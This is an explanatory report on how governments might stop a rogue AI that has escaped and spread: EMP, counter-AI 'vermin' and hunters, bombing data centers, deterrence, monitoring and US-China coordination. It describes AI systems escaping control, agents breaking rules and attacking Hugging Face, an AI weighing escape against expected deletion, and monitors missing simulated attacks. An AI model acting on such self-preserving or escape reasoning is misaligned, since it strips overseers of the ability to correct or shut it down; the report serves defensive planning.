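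Walls weaken the field. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, so the same wire would pick up only 50 volts. Brick and concrete protect less, but still significantly. The damage also depends on which way the wires point, whether the device is on and how well its maker has protected it against static electricity. Large data centers may be especially well shielded because of their materials and design, so a pulse might damage the electronics in houses and small offices more than the servers running the AI.

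Vermeer also worked out how many weapons would be necessary. To produce the strongest field on the ground, a bomb has to explode less than 100 kilometers up. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometers, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000, an area roughly the size of South Korea. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land. Covering a tenth of it would take

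15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Covering the contiguous United States with electromagnetic pulses would take between 50 and 100 nuclear explosions. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how much. An AI with copies in several regions might have time to react after the first explosion.

Officials would need far fewer bombs if they knew which data centers to target. But they could then try to cut the power to those data centers instead, which would harm fewer people and wouldn't look like a nuclear attack. The case for a pulse is therefore strongest when nobody knows where the copies are, which is also when it would take the most bombs.

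Four assumptions have to hold for the plan to make sense:

1. The pulse would do enough damage to the electronics that the AI needs. Vermeer thinks nobody could find this out without setting off a real one.
2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads, and enough missiles to deliver them.
3. The pulse would hurt the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
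4. No other nuclear power would respond with a massive counterattack.

The third assumption is doubtful because the slow part of the pulse can wreck power grids. Data centers have backup generators, but most homes and shops don't. If an AI restored itself from a shielded machine, it would face people who had destroyed their own power and communications.

The fourth assumption creates a different problem, because other countries would see missiles and nuclear explosions damaging their infrastructure. Vermeer notes that without credible communication this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. The United States could try to explain itself first. A government that believed the explanation could switch off its own data centers, which would make the pulse less necessary there, but one that didn't believe it might retaliate.

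Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions could hold, especially for a worldwide attack. Even if the other three were certain, the uncertainty about electronics would make the attack a desperate gamble.

### AI that competes with a rogue AI for compute

The two counter-AI proposals would do less physical damage than a pulse, but nobody has built either. One, from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would work somewhat like malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers, except that their calculations would be useless.

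The vermin could block a large model by filling only part of a server's memory. The trillion-weight model leaves only 128 gigabytes free on a server of eight H200s, so a program occupying 130 gigabytes would keep it from fitting. The AI could respond by storing each weight in half a byte, and the program would then have to occupy more than 628 gigabytes.

Vermin programs designed only to consume compute can't distinguish a rogue AI's server from a hospital's. If the AI is using 1% of the world's chips and the vermin spread evenly, 99% of the compute they consume will belong to other users. The result would resemble a worldwide data-center shutdown that nobody could limit to particular places.

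Vermeer says the vermin would have to be good at breaking into machines and able to modify themselves, so that the rogue AI couldn't simply learn to remove them. Ideally they would also have a built-in kill switch for use after the crisis, but he considers this optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Without one, people could get rid of the AI and be left with self-modifying vermin designed to be hard to remove.

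### AI that hunts a rogue AI

The other proposal, "hunter/killer AI", would search for the rogue AI and remove it from each machine. It is the only one of RAND's worldwide measures that aims directly at eradication. It would need to be very accurate. If it checked ten million machines, 1,000 of which held copies, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would disable about 10,000 machines that held no copy.

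Something a little like this happened in 2003, when the Blaster worm was spreading among Windows computers. An unknown programmer released another worm, Welchia, that used the same flaw to enter the machines, delete Blaster and install Microsoft's fix. Welchia removed many infections but created so much traffic that it overloaded networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. Its author had at least programmed it to delete itself the following year. A hunter AI would be far more complicated, and its target could fight back.

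Vermeer thinks it may be impossible to make a hunter AI that is both effective and safe. The limits that keep it under human control could also prevent it from beating a rogue AI without them. Its main advantage would be legitimate access to whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to find machines it could break into. He thinks this might make up for the restrictions, provided that more compute makes an AI more capable in this kind of contest.

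That advantage is least certain in the entrenched case, where the rogue AI may already control large amounts of compute. The AI researcher Nate Soares told Vox that he broadly agreed with the RAND paper's conclusions, but he was even more sceptical than Vermeer about using AI to control AI.

A more limited hunter AI might be worth building for use against weaker escaped AIs. It could search only the machines of companies that had agreed to let it in, report what it found and leave the deletion to people. It would not need to break into any machines, and a mistake would lead to an unnecessary inspection rather than the deletion of a hospital's records. It would miss machines whose owners refused, so it would be more useful for containing an AI than for eradicating it.

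The three worldwide measures could also interfere with each other. Vermeer suggests layers of defence, in which counter-AI attacks the rogue AI first, internet shutdowns then limit its spread, and a nuclear pulse is the last resort. A hunter needs the network to reach the rogue AI's copies, so if officials cut the internet first, it could clean only the machines it had already entered. Releasing vermin alongside the hunter could also take compute from both the hunter and the rogue AI.

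### Bombing data centers

Vermeer set aside bombs, missiles and high-powered microwave weapons because they would be hard to use worldwide. A few months later, a war provided evidence of how bombs and drones affect data centers.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack took two of the three AWS availability zones in the Emirates offline, although AWS keeps zones separate so that one accident won't disable them all. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-center reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the damage disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and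 food delivery.

On March 24, Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported further disruption in Bahrain, where AWS was helping customers move to other parts of the world. In April, a second zone failed, which took the whole Bahrain region offline.

In September, AWS said it could not recover anything customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the zones in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes a statement in which AWS said most customers had already resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

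An attack like this could permanently destroy a copy of an AI, which no internet shutdown can do. But it would fail to stop the AI, because the AI could keep a backup on another continent. Backups elsewhere are also why most AWS customers recovered. An AI would be simpler to restore than a bank, since its weights are one large file, while a bank has thousands of connected records and programs. Customers had weeks to move between the first strikes and the loss of the whole Bahrain region, and an AI would need much less time.

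Governments would rarely need to bomb a data center on their own territory, since police could turn off the machines instead. They might consider bombing if the data center is in a country that refuses to act, or if the AI controls weapons or robots that can keep people out. Bombing a data center in another country risks a war. Nobody has seen an AI defend a building with weapons or robots, and by the time one could, it would probably have copies elsewhere. Data centers may also become harder to hit, since officials in the Emirates have hinted at building them underground.

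Soares told The Spectator that countries should be prepared to bomb data centers as a last resort to enforce a treaty banning work that could lead to superintelligence. The target would be a known site with enough chips to train a very advanced model, and there are relatively few of those. Once a model has escaped, bombing a site would hit only one of the many places where it could run. So even if his argument justifies bombing to enforce a treaty, it doesn't support bombing to stop an AI that has already spread.

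### Whether threats could hold a rogue AI back

If attacking a rogue AI would do so much damage, people might hope to deter it by threatening an attack. Governments have a lot of experience deterring each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" for deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States publicly commit to responses such as economic sanctions if another country steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure.

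Both proposals are about deterring governments. Governments have territory, economies and leaders who want to survive, and they usually understand threats. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue that deterrence works only against an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change its behaviour. They doubt that a highly capable AI would share a government's incentives. Once it could copy itself and secure its own compute or energy, sanctions, lawsuits and perhaps even military force might lose their effect.

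Recent incidents provide little support for deterrence either. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies theories of human crime to cases of AI misbehaviour, compares several incidents and finds none in which an AI resembles an offender who holds back because they expect punishment. Outside those incidents, it finds two cases that resemble offenders who react to punishment by changing how they break the rules. It warns that if training is the only way to punish an AI, the punishment may teach evasion. But nobody had made a serious threat to an escaped AI in these incidents, so they can't show how one would respond.

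A threat of deletion is less likely to deter an AI that already expects to be deleted. For example, an AI might value staying under human control at 10, a successful escape at 100 and deletion at 0. If it picks the option with the higher average value, it will try to escape whenever its chance of success is above 10%. But if it expects its developer to replace and delete it next week, staying is worth almost nothing to it. Even a 1% chance of escape is then worth taking, and the threat changes nothing. This is why Gruetzemacher thinks an AI expecting replacement might take the risk.

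Offering the AI something could therefore work better than a harsher threat. If the developer promised to store the AI's weights and perhaps run it again later, and this raised the value of staying to 30, the AI would need a 30% chance of success before it tried to leave. The AI would have to believe the promise and have goals that the developer could partly satisfy in ways people would accept.

*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, is more hopeful. It describes a rogue AI that considers designing a successor too risky, because the successor might not share its goals. Such an AI might choose to flee and protect its own existence, and the post suggests that people could use kill switches as leverage over it. This is plausible for an AI that depends on services people can withdraw, but less so for the AI in the RAND paper, which can survive without human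 help.

The threat also has to be credible. An AI might not believe a threat to shut down the internet for a month, since the shutdown could hurt people more than it hurt the AI. Revoking the AI's accounts or turning off a particular group of machines would do less damage, but a government would be much more likely to do it.

An AI might also read the plans in advance. Vox points out that if people know how bad their options are, the AI will probably know too. Generous and colleagues compare discussing these plans publicly to handing an adversary your war plans, because developers train AI systems on such material. But a secret plan is harder to practise, and foreign governments can't prepare to cooperate with it. The most useful plans may be those that still work after the AI has read them, such as one that relies on a physical switch operated by hand.

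Deterrence between states could make a rogue AI more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that countries might deter rivals by preparing their most advanced AI systems to act against those rivals, and so against large numbers of people. Training for that purpose could encourage the tendencies that would make an AI dangerous if it escaped. But according to the paper, countries would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so the additional risk is unclear.

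### Whether RAND's conclusions apply to smaller emergencies

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be effective or reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, which makes preventing the crisis extremely important. Vermeer also considers planning and coordination before a crisis essential, because one country acting alone at short notice would take great risks and probably fail.

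If the AI's location is known, a data-center operator can turn off its racks whether or not Vermeer's assumptions about retaliation and worldwide control hold, so the pessimism about tools doesn't apply in that case.

The scattered case is harder to judge. Smaller versions of the same measures avoid some of the worst problems. For example, a provider can block traffic from a few hundred suspicious machines and leave everyone else connected. According to Scribner, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. The company says it works even if an agent tries to evade it. That claim is about agents that rely on those credentials, so it wouldn't apply to a copy that had its own weights and a stolen server.

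These tools also work only if somebody notices the AI. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures don't measure how often monitoring would miss a real escape, but they suggest that targeted tools need better detection.

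Controls built into chips might reach widely and do less damage. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation, which Scribner describes as a kind of operating licence. Officials could let the licences of suspicious chips expire instead of destroying every computer in the region. If a licence lasted 30 days, however, an AI whose copies doubled every two days could turn one copy into more than 32,000 before the last licence expired, given enough chips. Daily licences would work much faster, but a fault in the licensing system could then stop legitimate users within a day. The think tank says existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Chips already in use without the controls would keep running.

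The case for emphasizing prevention is weaker in smaller emergencies, where responders have a reasonable chance of success and extra money for them may be well spent. That case also depends on what counts as prevention. Vermeer's more hopeful work with Heitzenrater is compatible with his pessimism about worldwide tools because it covers defences that people build beforehand, not ways to recover computers an AI has already taken over. If those defences worked, an AI might survive on the internet without being able to do enough harm to justify shutting the internet down.

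Vermeer's argument for planning applies to the widest range of threats. Generous and colleagues recommend an isolated machine for studying how rogue AI behaves in realistic conditions, dedicated response teams, and resources put in place before an AI escapes. These measures would be useful against a single agent on leased machines as well as a worldwide threat.

With enough planning, many local shutdowns could also replace a single global one. Vermeer says governments would then need to rely on rapid local, regional and national responses, coordinated with partners. Each country would use its own police, providers and data-center operators, so no country would have to seize foreign networks or detonate a nuclear weapon above its neighbours. But the AI would still have somewhere to run if even one country with suitable chips refused to take part or acted too late.

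## Whether governments could act together in time

If a rogue AI has copies in several countries, people have to stop it in all of them, but each government controls only its own police and data centers. Gruetzemacher observes that to respond to an AI entrenched around the world, governments would have to either coordinate or violate other countries' sovereignty. He also warns that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions, so even governments that want to cooperate might be too slow.

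### How long each step takes

A government has to work out what caused the attack, decide what to do, obtain legal authority, pass on the order, get people to carry it out and check that it worked. Nobody has timed these steps for a rogue AI that has spread across borders, but other emergencies show how much the time needed for each step can vary.

| Step | A fast example | A slow example |
|---|---|---|
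| Attribute the attack | OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents in 8–9 days | The US government publicly blamed North Korea for the WannaCry malware after seven months (2017) |
| Decide | Colonial Pipeline shut its US fuel pipeline in little more than an hour after finding a ransom note (2021) | OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking the rules about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and the tests continued |
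| Obtain authority | A US judge can issue a temporary restraining order in about a day | The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after its introduction |
| Pass on the order | Most of Egypt's internet routes disappeared within an hour (2011) | US officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader during the Cuban missile crisis (1962) |
| Carry it out | Controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft in two and a half hours after the September 11 attacks (2001) | OpenAI took ten days to shut down the last running version of its models |
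| Check that it worked | A technician can see at once that a rack has lost power | Nearly a million computers still had Conficker six years after defenders cut off its instructions |

Attribution is one of the slowest steps. Public attribution dates overstate the delay somewhat, because governments often know who attacked them before they say so. For example, British officials reportedly blamed North Korean hackers for WannaCry after about five weeks. But OpenAI needed more than a week even though it had the agents' records.

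In some of the fast examples, people acted without waiting to find out who was behind the attack. Colonial Pipeline didn't know who had broken into its computers, and US aviation officials didn't know who had hijacked the planes or whether more hijackers were in the air. They could act because stopping the pipeline and landing the planes made sense whoever was responsible. The aviation officials also had the authority to give the order and a radio link to every pilot. A government trying to switch off an AI would have to arrange similar authority and communication links beforehand.

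### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Other responses depend heavily on who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND put people in this position. RAND ran the same scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

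In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is behind it. The participants discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are seizing factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

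The participants' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

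A government can't easily do all of this at once. If American warships were heading for the Taiwan Strait, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an American request for help with a rogue AI. If China really had attacked, telling it which American networks were failing would help it attack again. Waiting for better evidence avoids both mistakes but gives a rogue AI more time. Participants also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

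They looked for responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures could begin in the first week, while investigators were still looking for the cause.

### What the participants asked for

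Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, where they all were or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. Private companies own most of these systems and foreign companies make some of them, so the government would need contacts at both. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines in case an attacker took over the software.

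They also wanted to be able to analyse an AI model quickly, identify where it came from and tell whether an attack was deliberate. They noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, so the government might need an agreement with the AI developers. In the second turn, they asked what the AI wanted and how to communicate with it.

Participants in every run thought that stopping a rogue AI would require cooperation with China, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing that officials had used before a crisis. They also asked for ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the emergency. These requests could conflict, because moving forces to deter China might look like preparation for an attack, particularly if the back channel was new and nobody trusted it yet.

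In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks they would use to coordinate. In two runs, participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others thought civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Many participants thought existing capabilities weren't good enough and that responding effectively might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the second turn.

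### What the exercise can't show

As in the Washington game, the designers' assumptions explain some of the participants' pessimism. The designers also supplied the correct attribution after a week, so the exercise can show how much people want attribution, but not how long it would take or what they would do if the evidence stayed ambiguous for a month.

All the participants played American officials, so none of them had to persuade a Chinese government that was also under attack and had its own suspicions. They also didn't have to carry out their advice, so they couldn't discover practical problems such as a company's emergency phone number being out of date.

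The groups were small, and their membership varied widely. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group had eleven officials and no analysts, while another had one official and eleven analysts. Ideas that came up in all four groups, such as the need for attribution and for a link to Beijing, are therefore more convincing than those that came up in only one. But each run lasted only two hours, and a facilitator guided the discussion through prepared options.

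Smith and colleagues present the results as an initial view. They suggest giving future participants either a way to attribute the attack quickly or a ready-made response plan to criticise. Comparing those runs with the first four would give some idea of how much each preparation helps.

### Two countries that need each other

An example shows why trust matters. Suppose copies of a rogue AI are running in two countries, A and B. If the AI survives, it will do $100 billion of damage in each. A shutdown costs each country $30 billion and works only if both take part.

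| | B shuts down | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A shuts down | Each loses $30 billion | A loses $130 billion, B loses $100 billion |
| A doesn't | A loses $100 billion, B loses $130 billion | Each loses $100 billion |

If A is sure that B will act, A should act too, because losing $30 billion is better than losing $100 billion. If A is sure that B won't, a shutdown only adds to A's losses. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither country gains by cheating, but each could hold back because it expects the other to.

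Let p be the probability that B acts. A should act if its expected loss, in billions of dollars, is smaller than the loss from doing nothing:

30 + 100 × (1 − p) < 100

This is true when p, A's confidence in B, is greater than 0.3, which is the cost of the shutdown divided by the damage it would prevent. If the shutdown cost $60 billion, A would need 60% confidence. If better food stocks and backups reduced the cost to $15 billion, A would need only 15%, so preparation at home also makes cooperation easier.

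B has to be both willing and able to act. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B wants to shut the AI down, but only a 50% chance that B can find its copies, p is 0.45. The problem gets worse as more countries are involved. If ten countries all have to act and each is 95% likely to, any one of them can expect only a 63% chance that the other nine all will.

A penalty for not acting could work in theory. If government A had to pay $30 billion for doing nothing, it would have no reason to hold back, regardless of what it thought of government B. But nobody could collect that much from the United States or China during an emergency. Showing A that B's data centers are already going offline would be faster and cheaper.

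The example understates the benefit of acting alone, because a country that isolates its own infected machines may protect its own hospitals even if the AI survives abroad. If this halved the damage at home, A would lose $80 billion by acting alone, including the cost of the shutdown, and $100 billion by doing nothing. A should then act without waiting for B, and B would find it easier to trust A once it had. The measures that RAND's participants wanted regardless of who was responsible could also benefit a country that took them alone.

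### When one country pays more, or wants the AI for itself

Now suppose that most of the copies are in A, so the shutdown costs A $120 billion and B only $10 billion. Even if A trusts B completely, it won't want to act, because the shutdown would cost it more than the $100 billion of damage it would avoid. Together, the two countries would still gain, because they would spend $130 billion to prevent $200 billion of damage. Both would be better off if B paid A between $20 billion and $90 billion to take part.

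In this case, money or a threat of sanctions could change A's decision, while reassurance wouldn't. But the countries would have to agree on an amount while the AI was spreading. A might hold out for more, and B might suspect A of exaggerating its costs. The countries could avoid some of these problems by agreeing beforehand to share the costs of an emergency shutdown.

The hardest case is a country that hopes to capture the AI. Suppose country B thinks it might be able to keep a copy running under its own control. It expects to gain $50 billion if it succeeds and to suffer $100 billion of damage from the AI if it fails. Shutting the AI down would cost B $30 billion, so B would prefer the gamble if it put its chance of success above about 47%. If B valued the captured AI at $200 billion, that threshold would fall to about 23%.

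B might be badly wrong about its chances, since the AI had already escaped from people who thought they controlled it, but A can't count on B to realise this. If A suspects that B is keeping a copy, A may keep one too so that it doesn't fall behind. The countries would need inspections or penalties to prevent this, but as Barnett points out, a government that has deleted every copy of a model still has no easy way to prove it.

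### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to build the back channel that RAND's participants wanted. On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same two agreements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

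The announcement left out most of what officials would need in an emergency. It gave no start date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what information the governments would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called the channel an emergency hotline a few days earlier and included out-of-control agents among the main risks.

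Chinese officials planned to discuss some of the missing details in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The planned topics included what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, how soon a country must report an incident, and what happens if it doesn't. The article says both governments need to know about an escape immediately.

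Governments can pass on only what their own companies tell them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff to the channel. He thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be one likely trigger.

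In mid-November, it was still unclear what counted as an incident and who would answer at each end, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that AI agents in its infrastructure weren't a deliberate attack. The RAND exercise involved the same attribution problem, but here two governments would both need convincing.

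Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says they agreed to keep people involved in any military decisions made by AI. Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such a rule could make automatic retaliation for a rogue AI's attack less likely, but it wouldn't help anyone shut the AI down.

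Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks aimed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27. In early December, public reports still did not make clear whether that round had taken place or whether anyone could use the channel yet.

A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. Under a 1998 agreement, the US and Chinese militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after a senior US politician visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, during the suspension, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from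 his American counterpart.

Crisis communication between China and the United States shows signs of improvement. Military officials from the two countries discussed it in Washington on November 2 and 3 and met again in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the countries need a habit of talking before an AI crisis. The two governments could build that habit by sending routine reports and test messages over the AI channel, which would also show whether anyone answers at night.

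### Emergency powers in Britain, the European Union and China

A government that receives a warning still needs the power to act on it. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the UK government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis and relied too much on companies' voluntary commitments, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. TIME's *Preparing for an AI Emergency* reports that the Centre wanted officials to be able to restrict public access to AI models and make companies share information in an emergency. Gruetzemacher cites a 2026 study by the Centre on gaps in how the UK government handles loss of control.

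Britain has a broad emergency law, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make temporary regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament if an emergency threatens serious damage, such as disruption to food, energy or health services. Ministers could probably use it to order a British data center to switch off. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days.

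The Act is less useful for noticing an escape early, because ministers can use it only if they have evidence of an urgent threat, and the companies may have that evidence. Ministers have also been reluctant to use these powers, and introduced a separate law for the Covid-19 pandemic. Mason, in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, writes that many people consider the powers inadequate for a war. He adds that in 2004 Britain gave up its "War Book", a set of detailed emergency plans for each government department. A plan like that could list which data centers an official should call and what to say.

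The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call for Views* (2026) ran from July to October 2026, so the UK government may change the Act. But in September it rejected a proposal for a specific power to shut down AI in an emergency.

The European Union has more detailed reporting rules. Cloud and data-center companies must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant security incident. Developers of the most advanced models who follow the EU's voluntary code have five days to first report a serious security breach, including a model copying out its own weights.

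The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, this power would do little about copies the developer can't control. The Commission would need help from national authorities to enter a data center, so a shutdown across the EU could involve 27 governments.

China has broader powers to cut off networks. With the State Council's approval, its authorities can restrict communications in a particular region during a major security incident. They did something similar after riots in Xinjiang in 2009, cutting most internet access for over 20 million people for about ten months. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour.

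These powers could help China pass on and carry out an order faster, but they may not help it discover a problem sooner, because local officials might hide bad news. In Wuhan, police reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new coronavirus, weeks before the authorities locked down the city.

### Whether a visible crisis would bring cooperation

Optimists can point out that governments have worked together quickly when the danger was obvious. On September 11, 2001, Canada accepted more than 200 flights that could no longer land in the United States, even though there might have been hijackers on board. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, countries on both sides of the Cold War agreed on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents.

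A rogue AI could give governments an even clearer common interest. It might attack Chinese and American hospitals in the same week, and neither government would want software it couldn't control inside its power grid or army. The AI-incident channel also suggests that smaller scares can lead to agreements. The governments announced it only 66 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, though it is unclear how much the attack contributed.

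Some of the same history also supports pessimism. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident more than two days after it happened, and only after detectors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. The convention came too late to help anyone downwind. Covid-19 was visible everywhere, but the American and Chinese governments blamed each other for it and countries competed for masks and vaccines.

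AI is also part of the rivalry between the United States and China. On December 4, 2026, China warned against a "technological iron curtain" after the United States introduced new restrictions on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). In an emergency, American officials would have to ask Chinese companies to check chips the companies might not be allowed to have. The companies might reasonably worry that a list of those chips would go to the US Commerce Department.

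A government could also falsely blame a rogue AI for an attack it carried out deliberately. A rival's evidence against that claim might reveal how the rival gathers intelligence, and evidence from the attacked machines might be false. Mistakes are possible even without an escaped AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 an AI-generated analysis persuaded US forces that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear-weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst found that the analysis was wrong. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Huxiu is a secondary source, but the incident illustrates how little time there may be to correct a false accusation.

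The pattern of the damage would affect which side is right. An attack on only one country would look more like the work of a rival. But even a worldwide attack might leave governments unsure who was responsible, since RAND's participants were told of similar attacks in other countries and still had to consider whether China was behind them.

Governments could most plausibly cooperate quickly on measures that each can take on its own territory and that protect it even if others do nothing. A Chinese or American cloud company, for example, can block an AI's accounts without letting the other country's inspectors into its buildings. The governments would then only have to share a warning and enough technical detail to recognise the AI. Proving that the last copy was gone would take much more trust, because they would have to inspect each other's data centers or take each other's word.
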